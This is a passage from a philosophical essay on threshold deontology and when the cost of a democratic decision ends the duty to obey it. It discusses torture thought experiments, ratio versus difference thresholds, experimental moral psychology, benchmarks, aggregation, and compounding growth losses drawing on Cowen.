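Alexander's cases assume that torturing an innocent person becomes permissible when it would save 100 lives. In one, which Cook quotes, the police know that a terrorist has hidden a bomb near 99 hostages. They could make the terrorist talk by torturing his innocent mother, but only 99 lives are at risk. So they trick a man in a wheelchair into moving close to the bomb, where he too will die if it explodes. With 100 lives now at risk, the torture becomes permissible, and everyone escapes the bomb.

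The police seem to have done the man a favour, since he might have been injured where he was. He might even have agreed to move if they had asked. But Alexander thinks threshold deontologists should not count people who volunteer to be in danger, because if they did, any large enough crowd could make torture permissible by walking towards a bomb. The police can therefore reach the threshold by deceiving the man into moving, but not by asking him to move.

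Cook answers that the police were wrong to trick the man, even though the torture became permissible afterwards. One reason is that the trick saved only 99 people from death, since the man had previously faced only an injury. The strange result remains, though, because the police's wrongdoing still makes the torture permissible.

In another case, 100 hostages are each threatened by a separate bomb. The police torture the mother, and the terrorist reveals where one hostage is. Only 99 are now in danger, so it seems the police must stop, having tortured someone to save a single life. Cook says they should treat the torture as one process, which is justified from start to finish if it saves all 100 people. It follows that if the terrorist stops talking after 50 rescues, the torture was never permissible. The police then can't know whether they are acting rightly until it is too late to matter.

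Alexander also supposes that the police torture the terrorist's brother and sister together, although saving 100 lives would justify torturing only one of them. Have the police wronged both siblings or only one, and if only one, which? Mass disobedience raises a similar question. If a loss justifies 500 people in refusing to pay a tax, but 1,000 refuse, nobody can say which 500 acted wrongly.

Adding conditions to a threshold can create new sharp cutoffs. Samantha Brennan proposed in 1995 that preventing harm to others should justify infringing a person's right only if at least one of those others has as much at stake as that person. Under this rule, nobody may remove one person's arm to save a million other people's thumbs. Cook objects that the thumbs could suddenly start to count if one person whose arm was in danger joined the million.

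The case of the man in the wheelchair has a political version. Suppose *T* is 20% and a new policy will cost 19%. A minister who hates the policy adds a pointless licensing rule that raises the cost to 20%. Officials may now refuse to carry out any of the package, and if they do, the country ends up richer than it would have been without the sabotage. Opponents outside government could do something similar by closing profitable factories in protest.

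A defender could refuse to count any loss that people cause in order to reach the threshold, just as Alexander refuses to count volunteers. This rule is sensible and probably the best answer to the complaint about perverse incentives, but applying it requires finding out why people acted. The loss from a licensing rule would count if a minister added the rule through incompetence, but not if the minister added it to reach the threshold.

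### Two citizens with different thresholds

Nadia thinks that a democratic decision stops binding when it costs 15% of a year's income, and Omar thinks it stops at 25%. Their fellow citizens then choose policy (a), which Nadia and Omar agree costs 20%. Nadia concludes that people may disobey, while Omar thinks that everyone must comply, including Nadia. Better economic evidence wouldn't settle their disagreement, which is about how much loss is too much.

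A philosopher might tell them that the threshold is vague and that 20% falls within the vague zone, so neither Nadia nor Omar is mistaken. This may be acceptable for someone making a private choice, who can be cautious or just pick an option. It is much less helpful for a theory of authority, because a central purpose of authority is to settle what people should do when they disagree. Within the vague zone, the theory leaves them with a second disagreement besides the one that led them to vote.

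If people may either comply or disobey when the loss is within Cook's range of 15% to 25%, they have no duty to comply. Authority therefore ends at 15%, and Omar's higher figure marks only the point at which people might have to resist.

The opposite rule would treat a decision as binding until the loss has clearly passed the zone, so authority would last up to a loss of 25%. Because this rule presumes in favour of compliance, it would let the vote settle more disputes, which is a reason to prefer it. But Nadia doesn't think a 20% loss is an unclear case, so she would object that the rule is just Omar's threshold described as caution.

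The problem grows with the population. Suppose that people's thresholds are spread evenly between 15% and 25% in a country of ten million. After a loss of 16%, one million people think that the decision no longer binds. After a loss of 20%, five million think so, and after 24%, nine million. Support for the policy falls gradually, but at 20%, half the population feels free to stop complying, and the other half must keep the policy going alone or give it up.

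Nadia and Omar would do better to agree on a figure before they know which policies it will affect. If they choose 20%, policy (a) just reaches the limit and no longer binds. Omar will disagree with that result, but he has the same kind of reason to accept it as people who lose a vote. The result came from a fair rule for settling a common question. The next difficulty is how ten million people could choose the figure.

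### Voting on the threshold

Voting is the obvious way to set *T*. That vote would itself be a democratic decision, so on a threshold view it would bind only if the loss it caused were below *T*.

Suppose the law sets the threshold at a 20% loss, and a majority wants a policy that would cause a 25% loss. The majority first votes to raise the threshold to 30%, knowing that the policy will follow. If we count the policy's 25% loss as a result of that first vote, the vote has authority under the new threshold but not under the old one.

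Keeping the old threshold until people validly replace it blocks the manoeuvre, but it can't explain the authority of the first threshold, which had no predecessor. It also doesn't help if an earlier majority chose badly. If the first vote set *T* at 90%, later generations would have to comply with almost any ruinous decision.

If there is no correct threshold apart from the vote, and the vote creates *T*, then a majority that can choose any figure can also remove the limit on its own power. Nadia would have no complaint if the majority chose 90%. If there is a correct threshold, the vote can't change it, and Nadia can say that the majority got it wrong, just as she can about a tax or an import ban.

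Ellis's Legal Model suggests a position between these two. Independent arguments would establish a range, for example 15% to 25%, and a vote would choose a point within it. Nadia would then have to accept 25% if the majority chose it, but not 90%. The vote would settle the exact threshold, which philosophical argument can't determine, without giving the majority unlimited power. But people may also disagree about the range, which raises the earlier question of who judges whether a decision has crossed a limit.

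Two rules would make it harder for a majority to change *T* for its own convenience. A country could delay any change until after the next election, when today's majority may have lost power. It could also require two-thirds of the vote, although a little over a third of the voters could then keep a badly chosen figure in place. Each rule makes it more likely that people will choose the figure without a particular policy in mind, though neither shows that the figure is correct.

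### Estimates near the line

Once a country has a public figure for *T*, its politicians have a reason to care whether an estimate falls above or below it. Suppose *T* is 20% and honest economists put the loss from a policy anywhere between 17% and 23%. The government can quote a respectable economist who estimates 17%, and its opponents can quote one who estimates 23%.

Exaggeration is mainly a problem near the threshold. Suppose people may disobey once a policy causes a 20% loss. If the true loss is 4%, opponents must claim five times that to justify disobedience, and most people would notice. If it is 19%, they need to add only one point. A threshold could therefore make public debate least reliable in the cases where people most need a good estimate.

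A vague threshold gives parties less reason to exaggerate a loss slightly, because no single percentage point determines whether people must obey. But it also gives them more cases to dispute. Attaching modest consequences to several figures may help more. For example, an estimated loss of 15% might require a longer debate and a loss of 20% might require a second vote, while only a much larger loss would affect the duty to obey. A party that moved an estimate from 19% to 20% would then gain a second vote rather than permission to disobey.

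Governments could also stay under a threshold by dividing a policy into parts. Tarsney discusses a similar problem with probability thresholds. Suppose a person may take a risk of breaking a promise if it is below 50%. Two separate acts that each carry a 30% risk are then both permissible. But if the risks are independent, the chance of breaking at least one promise is 1 − 0.7², or 51%, so the two acts together exceed the limit. Similarly, a government could present a policy that causes a 24% loss as two bills that each cause a 12% loss. The obvious remedy is to assess related bills together, but then the parties will argue about which bills are related.

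Moving the benchmark may be easier than any of these tactics. Suppose average income is 33,000 under the government's policy and would have been 42,000 under the best alternative. The loss is 9,000, or about 21%. If the government persuades people that the alternative would have produced only 40,000, the loss falls to 7,000, or 17.5%, even though the policy is unchanged and nobody disputes its results.

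## Should the threshold be an absolute amount or relative to something?

An absolute threshold is an amount of loss or a minimum level of well-being, while a relative threshold is a share or a ratio, so defenders of a threshold view have at least four rules to choose from. A loss of 9,000 per person is about 21% of a benchmark of 42,000, but 75% of a benchmark of 12,000. If *T* is a sum of money, the two losses are equally close to it. If *T* is a percentage, the second loss is much closer to it, or much further past it.

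### Four rules

Let *m* be the income of the poorest person under the decision, *Y* the average income under the benchmark, and *L* the average loss per head. As in the algebra for the sliding scale, *B* is the harm that a breach of duty would avert and *w* is the wrongness of the breach. The remaining letters stand for figures that somebody has to choose. A decision binds if and only if:

- nobody falls below a floor: *m* ≥ *F*
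- the loss is smaller than a fixed amount: *L* < *A*
- the loss is smaller than a share of the benchmark: *L*/*Y* < *s*
- the ratio of loss avoided to wrong done is low enough: *B*/*w* ≤ *k*

Suppose a decision costs each person 8,000, both in a country where everyone earns 40,000 a year and in one where everyone earns 4,000. People in the richer country pay within a year and keep 32,000. In the poorer country, the loss is two years' income, so people borrow the money and repay 800 a year for ten years, which leaves them 3,200 a year (ignoring interest). Suppose also that blocking the decision would avert the whole loss but wrong fellow citizens, and that this wrong is as bad as losing 5% of a year's income.

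| Rule | Income of 40,000 | Income of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Floor of 3,500 | 32,000: binds | 3,200: does not bind |
| Fixed amount of 10,000 | 8,000: binds | 8,000: binds |
| Share of 15% | 20%: does not bind | 200%: does not bind |
| Ratio of 10 | 20 ÷ 5 = 4: binds | 200 ÷ 5 = 40: does not bind |

The fixed amount gives the least plausible result, since people in the poorer country must accept losing two years' income. Lowering *A* to 5,000 would release them from the duty to obey, but it would also release people who earn 400,000 when a decision costs them little more than 1% of a year's income. The same problem arises within one country over time. At 3% growth, income doubles in about 24 years, so a fixed amount falls to half its original share of income.

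A floor like Christiano's economic minimum protects the poor but ignores large losses to everyone else. If no available policy would bring everyone up to the floor, the rule also implies that no decision binds, however good it is. A sensible version would therefore count only people whom another policy would have kept above the floor.

If the threshold is a share of income, losing a fifth of one's income counts as equally serious for everyone. That would be right if well-being rose with the logarithm of income, but going from 40,000 to 32,000 for a year might mean cheaper holidays, while going from 4,000 to 3,200 might mean hunger. A defender could combine the two rules, so that a decision binds only if *m* ≥ *F* and *L*/*Y* < *s*. That seems better than either rule alone, though it leaves two figures to justify.

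A ratio depends on how bad the disobedience is as well as on the size of the loss. If ignoring a parking rule is only as bad as losing 1% of a year's income, and general disobedience of this kind would avert the loss, the ratio in the richer country is 20 rather than 4, and people may disobey. Moore's principle in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, that the most stringent obligation prevails, amounts to a ratio of 1 if both obligations can be measured on a single scale of stringency.

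But the result also depends on the units for *w*. If the wrong of blocking the decision is worth 5% of a year's income in both countries, a threshold ratio of 10 works like a share of 50%. If it is worth 2,000 in both, the ratio is 4 in both, and the rule works like a fixed amount of 20,000. So anyone who uses a ratio still faces the choice between absolute and relative thresholds until they can say how the wrong of disobedience compares with money.

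### Experiments on ratios and differences

Lives are easier to compare than money and disobedience, and researchers have studied which rule people seem to use for them. *Beyond killing one to save five* (Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between a ratio threshold and a difference threshold. A ratio threshold permits killing if the number of lives saved divided by the number ended exceeds a certain figure. A difference threshold uses the number saved minus the number ended instead.

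In the first experiment, 110 online participants each read about one plan to save people from a terrorist attack by killing one or more bystanders. They rated their confidence that somebody should carry it out, from −5 (very confident that they should not) to 5 (very confident that they should).

| Plan | Ratio | Net lives saved | Average rating | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill 99 to save 100 | 1.01 | 1 | −2.23 | 27% |
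| Kill 1 to save 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.11 | 48% |
| Kill 1 to save 100 | 100 | 99 | 2.20 | 80% |

Killing 99 to save 100 and killing one to save two both save one life on balance, but participants rated the second plan much higher. (The gap between 27% and 48% was not statistically significant, although the gap in average ratings was.)

The next two experiments kept the ratio at 2 and changed the numbers. When 135 people rated plans to kill 1 to save 2, 10 to save 20, or 100 to save 200, the averages were −0.16, 0.00 and 0.27. Another 129 people read a more detailed story in which Bob can destroy a missile heading for a house, but the explosion will kill people in a field below. The averages were higher, at 2.00, 2.30 and 1.85, but again they hardly depended on the numbers. These experiments could reliably detect only medium-to-large effects, so the difference between the number saved and the number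 killed might still matter a little, though clearly much less than the ratio.

Ryazanov and colleagues conclude that people's judgements fit threshold deontology better than absolutism or consequentialism. *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, by the same team (Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues), considers a consequentialist who counts killings as worse than other deaths. In the cases tested, the people in danger will also be killed, so this consequentialist should approve of killing 99 to save 100, but most participants didn't. However, a consequentialist who gives extra weight to the agent's *own* killings would approve only above a certain ratio of people saved to people killed, like a threshold deontologist, so the experiments can't distinguish between these two views.

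The results also can't show whether anyone has a strict threshold, because each participant rated only one plan. The average could rise because different people have different thresholds, or because everyone weighs the numbers and gradually becomes more confident.

These results are only weak evidence about political authority, because nobody in the stories had voted on anything and disobeying a law is usually a much smaller wrong than killing. The experiments also don't support setting the threshold as a share of the benchmark, since the ratio they varied compares people saved with people killed. As Ryazanov and colleagues point out, an act isn't permissible just because most people judge it to be, although philosophers can treat such judgements as evidence.

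Two later experiments may be more useful here because they concern uncertainty. In one, participants judged a 1% chance of killing 100 people much like the certainty of killing one. In the other, 603 participants considered killing some people to protect others from a missile. When the missile was certain to hit, 84% were in favour, but only 40% were when it had a 1% chance of hitting and would kill a hundred times as many people. If people think similarly about politics, they will be reluctant to excuse disobedience that prevents an enormous but uncertain loss, which is what most forecasts of economic ruin describe.

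### Is a large trade just many small ones?

Nelkin and colleagues suggest that participants may be right to prefer a ratio. Killing 100 people to save 200 seems equivalent to 100 separate trades, each of which kills one person to save two. If one such trade is wrong, it is hard to see how making 100 of them could be right. They offer this argument as a starting point that needs more work.

The argument applies to democratic authority. Suppose a decision costs 80 billion in a country of ten million people, and a similar decision costs 800 billion in a country of 100 million. An official who blocks the second decision saves ten times as much money but also overrides ten times as many citizens. We could think of the larger country as ten copies of the smaller one, so if the decision binds in the smaller country, it should bind in the larger one too. Defenders of a threshold should therefore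 use the loss per person rather than the national total.

However, the argument assumes that judgements about separate trades carry over to all of them together. Huemer (2009), in *A Paradox for Weak Deontology*, describes a case in which this assumption creates a problem for deontologists. Mary works in a prison where two people are being tortured, and she cannot stop the torture completely. Turning one dial adds one unit to the first prisoner's pain and takes two units from the second prisoner's. Turning another dial does the same with the prisoners swapped. Most deontologists think it is wrong to increase one person's torture to spare another twice as much, so each turn seems wrong. But if Mary turns both dials, each prisoner suffers one unit less, which seems clearly permissible.

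Huemer accepts that if one act is wrong, and a second is wrong given the first, then doing both is wrong. Since turning both dials is permissible, he concludes that the deontological prohibition is false. Anyone who defends a ratio by dividing a large trade into small ones relies on a similar principle, so they must answer him. The best answer is probably that each prisoner gains more than they lose, while nobody compensates the 100 people who die to save 200. The argument from small trades would then apply only when the losses and gains fall on different people.

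Economic policies are often more like the dials. Suppose that a trade reform costs each farmer 100 and saves each town worker 200, while a housing reform costs each town worker 100 and saves each farmer 200. Each reform on its own harms one group, but the two together leave everyone 100 better off. A threshold on losses should therefore apply to the whole package when the same people gain and lose.

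A constant ratio is also hard to defend when the numbers are very large. Wonnell (2011), in *Deontology, Thresholds, and Efficiency*, discusses Zamir and Medina's *Law, Economics, and Morality* (2010), which defends constraints that give way when enough is at stake. Wonnell considers someone who would kill ten innocent people only to save 10,000, a ratio of 1,000 to one. The same ratio would forbid this person to use an atomic bomb that would kill ten million innocent people but save the entire human race of seven billion, because the bomb would save only 700 people for each person killed. Wonnell thinks the two choices are morally separate and that no linear rule fits both.

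One reply is that human extinction is worse than seven billion deaths, since it also prevents future people from ever living. If we count those people, the ratio may be well above 1,000. The example would then show that counting only present lives understates the loss, not that a constant ratio is wrong.

Another reply is to let the required ratio fall as the numbers rise. It would only have to fall from 1,000 to just under 700 while the number of people killed rose a millionfold. But this conflicts with the argument from small trades. Using the bomb is equivalent to making a million trades that each kill ten people to save 7,000, so a falling ratio would make it right to carry out all the trades together even though each would be wrong alone.

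The argument from small trades seems the weaker of the two, because losses can interact. A country that closes one hospital in a hundred can send the patients elsewhere, but closing all of them is much more than a hundred times as bad. People can likewise adapt to losing the first 20% of their income, but they cannot survive losing the last 20%. A ratio is therefore most reliable for losses well short of collapse.

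A difference threshold does even worse with large numbers. If killing ten people to save 10,000 is barely permissible, a net gain of 9,990 lives is enough. Killing a million people to save 1,009,990 would then be permissible too.

### Measured against what?

Wonnell also warns that politicians could abuse constraints of this kind, because they have so much freedom to decide which acts the constraints cover and when the constraints give way. The choice of benchmark gives them even more freedom. Suppose that income is 40,000, that voters choose a policy which raises it to 41,000, and that the best available policy would have raised it to 50,000. The new income is 1,000 above the status quo, 29,000 above a decent minimum of 12,000, and 9,000, or 18%, below what the best available policy would have achieved. If *T* is 15%, the decision fails to bind only when the benchmark is the best available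 policy.

The status quo is the easiest benchmark to measure, because last year's income is already recorded, but it is a poor guide to what a decision has cost. If a drought would reduce income from 40,000 to 35,000 even under the best policy, and the chosen policy leaves people with 34,000, they are 6,000 worse off than before, although the vote cost them only 1,000. The status quo benchmark also favours existing arrangements, since voters who refuse every reform can keep a country poor for decades without causing any loss by this measure.

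A decent minimum avoids both problems, and Christiano's minimum outcome standard uses roughly this kind of benchmark. But a decent minimum makes the relative rules pointless, since the threshold then depends only on whether people have enough.

Measuring outcomes against the best available policy fits the ordinary idea of the loss from a mistake, which is the difference between what people have and what they could have had. "Available" has to mean that the policy would work if voters chose it, even when there is no prospect that they will. If it meant that the majority would actually accept the policy, then a policy the majority had just rejected would never have been available, and voters could hardly ever cause a loss.

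People can suffer a loss even while their income rises. Huemer defends this claim with the example of a torture machine that is malfunctioning, so the victim's pain is steadily falling. Jane, a sadist, turns up the dial to offset part of the fall. The pain still falls, but Jane has plainly harmed the victim, because it would have fallen further without her. Similarly, if income would grow by 3% a year without a new law, and the law reduces growth to 2%, it harms people even though they become richer every year.

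The comparison works less well if 3% growth requires a reform that the voters reject. Those voters are more like someone who declines to repair a machine than someone who turns up a dial. Policy (c) could describe either country, since it specifies only the two growth rates.

### Forgone gains

Missing out on a gain may count for less than suffering a harm. Alexander notes that consequences reach Moore's threshold especially by "averting horrible consequences as opposed to merely making people quite well off". Few people would torture an innocent person to double everyone's income, however large the population.

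To apply this to a democratic decision, we can divide the loss into two parts. Let *h* be the amount by which people end up below the status quo, and let *f* be the rest of the shortfall from the best available policy. The loss that counts towards the threshold is then

*h* + *gf*,

where *g* is a number from 0 to 1. If income falls from 40,000 to 32,000 when it could have stayed the same, *h* is 8,000 and all of it counts. If income stays at 40,000 when it could have risen to 48,000, *f* is 8,000. None of this counts if *g* is 0, and 2,000 of it counts if *g* is a quarter. Under policy (c), income rises every year, so if *g* is 0 the decision never stops binding, however far income ends up below the benchmark.

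The word "especially" suggests that for Moore *g* is low but not zero. Other writers do not draw the contrast. Ellis, in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, deliberately treats the good consequences of acting and the bad consequences of refraining alike, and Zamir and Medina hold that constraints may yield when enough good *or* bad is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an even stronger asymmetry, on which people have a duty not to make the world worse but no duty to make it better, and objects that consequentialists, who want the best outcome, have no clear reason to stop at not making it worse.

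There are reasons to set *g* below 1. People who lose 8,000 may have to sell a house or take a child out of college, while people who never receive an extra 8,000 have usually made no plans that depend on it. People may also have less of a complaint against voters who failed to help them than against voters who harmed them.

But Moore's contrast differs somewhat from the one between losses and forgone gains. A new vaccine is a gain, but it also averts something horrible. In a country where average income is 4,000, voters who reject a policy that would triple it may be leaving many children to die of preventable diseases. Tripling income in a country where everyone already has 40,000 might mostly make people quite well off. If what matters is how horrible the outcome is, *g* should be close to 1 for people near the floor and much lower for people far above it.

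The case for ignoring forgone gains is also weaker when the duty is less serious than the duty not to torture. Someone may reasonably break a promise to meet for lunch in order to attend the only interview for a much better job, even though nobody is harmed if the job goes to someone else. On a sliding scale, a large enough gain could excuse minor disobedience without excusing an official who blocks a vote.

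### When the alternative improves

If forgone gains count at all, a decision can lose its authority without making anyone poorer. Suppose a country's tax code gives it an average income of 40,000 and the best alternative would give it 44,000. The loss is 4,000, or about 9% of the income under the best alternative, well below a threshold of 15%. Then economists abroad invent a tax code that would raise income to 50,000. The loss is now 10,000, or 20%, so the duty to comply with the old code has ended, even though incomes and laws are the same and the voters have done nothing.

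If income stays at 40,000 and the threshold is a share *s* of what the best alternative would provide, the decision stops binding once that alternative reaches 40,000/(1 − *s*), or about 47,000 when *s* is 15%. Under a fixed threshold of 10,000, an improving alternative can also end the duty to obey, once it reaches 50,000. The invention does not have this effect under a floor or a status quo benchmark, because it changes neither.

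Some duties do depend on the alternatives in this way. A doctor who keeps prescribing an old drug after a much better one appears is failing the patients, even if they are no sicker than before. Walton's test for just institutions depends on the alternatives too.

But a doctor's duty is to do what is best for the patients, whereas the duty to obey a democratic decision is supposed to come from people's equal say in making it. An invention abroad doesn't make that say less equal. It is also odd that people would have to follow foreign news to know whether they must pay their taxes. If the new tax code turns out to depend on a trade partner that closes its border, the best alternative falls back to 44,000 and the duty to comply returns.

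One solution is to fix the benchmark at the time of the vote. The old tax code caused a loss of 9% by the benchmark of its day, so it keeps its authority until the voters can consider the new one. If they reject the new code, the threshold applies to that fresh decision, which has a loss of 20%. Authority would then lapse because of a choice the voters made. A government could avoid this by never putting the new code to a vote, so the rule would also need a deadline for reconsidering decisions when a much better alternative appears.

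### Small losses to many people

A threshold based on the average loss doesn't account for how the loss is distributed. If a decision costs a country of ten million people 80 billion, everyone might lose 8,000, or a million people might each lose 80,000 in homes and savings while the rest lose nothing. The average loss is 8,000 in both cases, so they fall on the same side of the threshold whether it is a fixed amount or a share of average income, even though most people would think the second case was worse.

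One could instead compare people one at a time, as Christiano does with rights. Someone who loses 80,000 then has a stronger complaint than anyone who loses 8,000, no matter how many people lose 8,000. But if a policy could save either one person's life or the legs of a thousand others, it seems wrong to ignore how many people would be harmed.

Many philosophers therefore prefer limited aggregation, on which smaller losses can together outweigh a graver one only if each is serious enough. On this view, a thousand lost legs can outweigh one death, but no number of broken fingernails can. Some versions make the standard relative, so that a loss counts only against losses that are not much worse.

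This comparative version can leave a country without a benchmark. Suppose it must choose between three health budgets. Budget X lets one person die, budget Y leaves ten people with severe disabilities, and budget Z leaves a hundred people with mild ones. X is better than Y if ten severe disabilities outweigh one death. Y is better than Z if a hundred mild disabilities outweigh ten severe ones. But Z is better than X, because mild disabilities are too minor to count against a death. Whichever budget the voters choose, another is better, so there is no best available policy to measure a loss against.

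An absolute line avoids the cycle. Losses above the line, such as death or serious disability, are all added up and weighed against one another, while losses below it never count against those above. In this example, if a country put mild disabilities above the line, it would have to add them to the other losses when comparing Z with X. If it put them below the line, it could no longer use them as a reason to prefer Y to Z. This is one more reason to include a floor in the threshold, even if the rest is relative.

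Small losses of income across a population can cause grave losses to a few people. If ten million people each lose 8 in income, the total is 80 million. Nobody will notice the missing 8, but the 80 million might have paid for ambulances that would have saved several lives. Those deaths count in full on any of these views. Whether a small average loss is trivial therefore depends on what the money would have bought.

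When a loss falls evenly, applying the threshold may not require adding people's losses together. If officials block policy (a), each citizen keeps 8,000 but is denied an equal say. Whether the 8,000 matters more than that denial will have much the same answer for one citizen as for ten million. But suppose that a decision will ruin a thousand people and that blocking it would override ten million voters. If small wrongs can never add up to outweigh a grave one, the voters' complaints cannot outweigh the ruin of even one person, and almost any decision that ruins somebody would lose its authority. A defender of democratic authority therefore has a reason to allow some adding up, because overriding a vote does a small wrong to each of a great many people.

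## Do lasting and compounding losses cross a threshold that a single sacrifice does not?

Losses can build up over years as well as across people. Policy (a) takes 20% of one starting year's income, or 8,000 a head, and is then over. Policies (b) and (c) look trivial beside it. In the first year, when the benchmark is 41,200, policy (b) costs 412 a head and policy (c) costs 400. But the gap under policy (b) stays at 1% of the benchmark, while under policy (c) the shortfall after *t* years is

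1 − (1.02/1.03)ᵗ.

This comes to about 9% after 10 years, 22% after 25 and 39% after 50, when average income is roughly 108,000 instead of 175,000.

### When each policy crosses the line

A threshold could apply to each year separately, comparing that year's income with that year's benchmark. Or it could apply to a running total of lost income, as a share of income in the starting year. The running totals below weight every year's loss equally.

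| Threshold | (a) One-time loss | (b) Level gap | (c) Compounding gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly shortfall of 15% | year 1 | never | year 17 |
| Yearly shortfall of 25% | never | never | year 30 |
| Running total of 15% | year 1 | year 13 | year 5 |
| Running total of 50% | never | year 31 | year 9 |

The single sacrifice under policy (a) crosses the low thresholds immediately, because the whole loss comes in one year, but it never reaches the high ones. The compounding loss under policy (c) takes longer to cross the low thresholds but eventually crosses the high ones too. By year 13, policy (c) has cost more than a full year's income at the starting level, which no one-year cut in income could do. But with a yearly threshold of 15%, the duty to obey would end sixteen years earlier under policy (a) than under policy (c).

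Running totals have the opposite fault, because any permanent loss eventually crosses the threshold. Suppose a vote permanently lowers income by 0.01%, or about 4 a head in the first year. If the economy grows at 3%, the total passes 50% of the starting year's income in year 169, but it would be absurd to say that the decision stops binding then. A defender of running totals must therefore stop counting at some date or give later losses less weight. Counting only the first ten years, for example, gives totals of 20% for policy (a), 12% for policy (b) and 64% for policy (c).

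### Cowen on growth and rights

The economist Tyler Cowen, in *The Case for the Longer Term*, gives a historical example of this arithmetic. If the United States had grown one percentage point a year more slowly from 1870 to 1990, its standard of living in 1990 would have been the same as Mexico's. The essay summarises Cowen's book *Stubborn Attachments*, which argues that societies should hold firmly to sustainable economic growth and absolute human rights. Cowen counts leisure and a sustainable environment as part of growth, along with measured output. Most policies help some people and harm others, and economists disagree about how to weigh the two groups. Cowen thinks growth largely avoids this problem because life in a much richer society is better for virtually everyone.

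Cowen's reason for making rights absolute, which Bryan Caplan quotes in Econlib's *Stubborn Detachments*, bears directly on *T*. He argues that if people could trade rights against other values, the benefits of faster growth would outweigh any right over a long enough period, and rights would no longer matter. So Cowen rejects such trades, except to prevent something like the end of the world.

Cowen doesn't discuss when citizens may disobey a vote, but the same reasoning applies. Under policy (c), the yearly shortfall eventually passes any percentage below 100, and the running total passes any sum of money. If all future losses count in full, the losses from a decision that permanently lowers growth will exceed any finite threshold for ending the duty to obey.

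A democrat could copy Cowen's solution and make the duty to obey nearly absolute. But Cowen's list of rights is deliberately short. It covers murder, torture and abuse, and doesn't include an equal vote. Ignoring a tariff is a much smaller wrong than torture, so it is hard to see why the duty to obey a tariff should have the same protection as the right not to be tortured. Caplan argues that even the short list rules out far more than Cowen accepts, including modern war, which predictably kills innocent people. An absolute duty to obey every democratic law would rule out much more than that. The alternative is to keep a finite threshold and find a reason why distant losses count for less.

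### How much should distant losses count?

Economists usually give later sums less weight by applying a discount rate. At a rate of 5%, a loss of 105 next year counts the same as a loss of 100 now. If *r* is the rate, the total losses from now on, in years of starting income, are

(b) 0.01 × 1.03/(*r* − 0.03)

(c) 1.03/(*r* − 0.03) − 1.02/(*r* − 0.02).

| Discount rate | (a) | (b) | (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
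| 4% | 0.2 | 1.0 | 52 |
| 5% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 17.5 |
| 7% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 5.4 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.15 | 2.0 |

At discount rates of 3% or below, the totals for policies (b) and (c) are infinite, because the losses grow at least as fast as the discount shrinks them. Policy (c) is the most costly at every rate in the table, but its total depends heavily on the rate and on losses in the distant future. At 5%, only about a third of the 17.5 years' income is lost in the first 50 years, and another third is lost after year 100, which is too far ahead for anyone to forecast the effects of a trade law.

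The choice of discount rate needs a justification, and the mere passage of time is a poor justification. At 5%, a loss of 1 today counts as much as a loss of about 131 in a century. In an interview on Conversations with Tyler (2018), Cowen says that rates of 5% or 7% can make a nickel today worth more than saving the world hundreds of years from now. He would discount financial flows, such as a firm's expected profits, but would apply a rate of about zero to people's well-being. On that view, a loss to someone in year 50 can count for less only if it does that person less harm or if we are less sure that it will happen.

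It may well do less harm. Joshua Kim, a sociologist who replied to Cowen, points out that today's grandchildren will be much richer than their grandparents even with mediocre growth, and asks why anyone should give up other goals to make them richer still. Under policy (c), people in year 50 earn nearly three times what people earn at the start. Suppose an extra unit of income does a person a quarter as much good once their income has doubled. The yearly harm from policy (c) then peaks around year 41, when it is about as bad as a 13% cut would have been in the starting year. After that it shrinks, even though the amount of income lost keeps growing. Measured this way, policy (c) never crosses a yearly threshold of 15%, while policy (a) crosses it immediately.

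That helps a defender of a yearly threshold more than a defender of a threshold for total harm, because the harm from policy (c), added up over all future years with no further discount, is still about 70 times the harm from policy (a). The assumption is also fairly strong. If well-being instead rises with the logarithm of income, a given percentage shortfall reduces well-being by the same amount however late it comes.

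Uncertainty is a better reason for giving distant losses less weight. In a 2019 Noahpinion review of Cowen's book, Noah Smith objects that we mostly don't know which policies raise growth over the very long run, and that some of those we favour might lower it. He says this risk acts as a sort of discount rate. Cowen partly agrees, since he thinks economists know more about which policies damage growth than about which significantly raise it.

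Suppose voters choose a policy that gives 2% annual growth over one that experts recommend, which has a 70% chance of giving 3% and a 30% chance of giving only 1%. Income would then be about 4% below the expected income under the experts' policy after 10 years, and 24% below it after 50 years. If 3% growth were certain, the shortfalls would be 9% and 39%. The uncertainty delays the shortfall from passing 15% until year 33 instead of year 17, but doesn't prevent it.

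### One vote, one term or the whole record

Fifty years of slow growth would result from a series of votes rather than a single one. If parliaments sit for four years and each adopts policy (c) after a fair election, the question is how much of the loss to attribute to the first vote.

Discounted at 5%, the losses during the first term alone come to about 0.1 of a year's income. But even if the next parliament adopts the best policy and growth returns to 3%, income stays 3.8% below the benchmark from then on, because it grows from a lower starting point. Even a single year of policy (c) leaves a permanent gap of about 1%, which is almost exactly the effect of policy (b). Counting the lasting gap from all four years brings the cost of the first term to about 1.9 years' income. The total reaches 17.5 years' income only if we also blame the first vote for every later parliament's choices.

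For an ordinary vote, 1.9 seems the fairest figure. It includes everything that will follow even if later voters choose well, and leaves out what they add by choosing badly. The philosopher Agnes Callard, also replying to Cowen, finds it hard to regard effects a thousand years away as the agent's own, and compares the agent to someone operating a puppet that operates another puppet. Later parliaments aren't puppets, so it is even harder to attribute what they do to the first vote. A vote for a fifty-year treaty that no later parliament can leave would be different, because it removes those later choices.

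So treating each later vote as a fresh decision greatly reduces the loss attributed to policy (c). But one term of slower growth still causes a loss more than nine times as large as the single sacrifice, provided that the gap it leaves never closes.

### When each decision is below the threshold

Suppose the threshold *T* is a yearly shortfall of 15%. Each parliament, measured from its own starting point, causes a shortfall of 3.8%, far below *T*. After four parliaments the combined shortfall is 14.5%, and in the first year of the fifth it passes *T*. It isn't obvious which decision, if any, has lost its authority.

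A similar problem arises with risk. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Jackson and Smith consider how someone who believes in absolute prohibitions should act when unsure whether an act is prohibited. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) extends the difficulty to any theory on which some reasons outweigh any amount of some other good. Such a theory could forbid any risk of the wrong, but then almost every act would be wrong. It could apply only when the wrong is certain, but then it would hardly ever apply. Or it could set a limit on acceptable risk.

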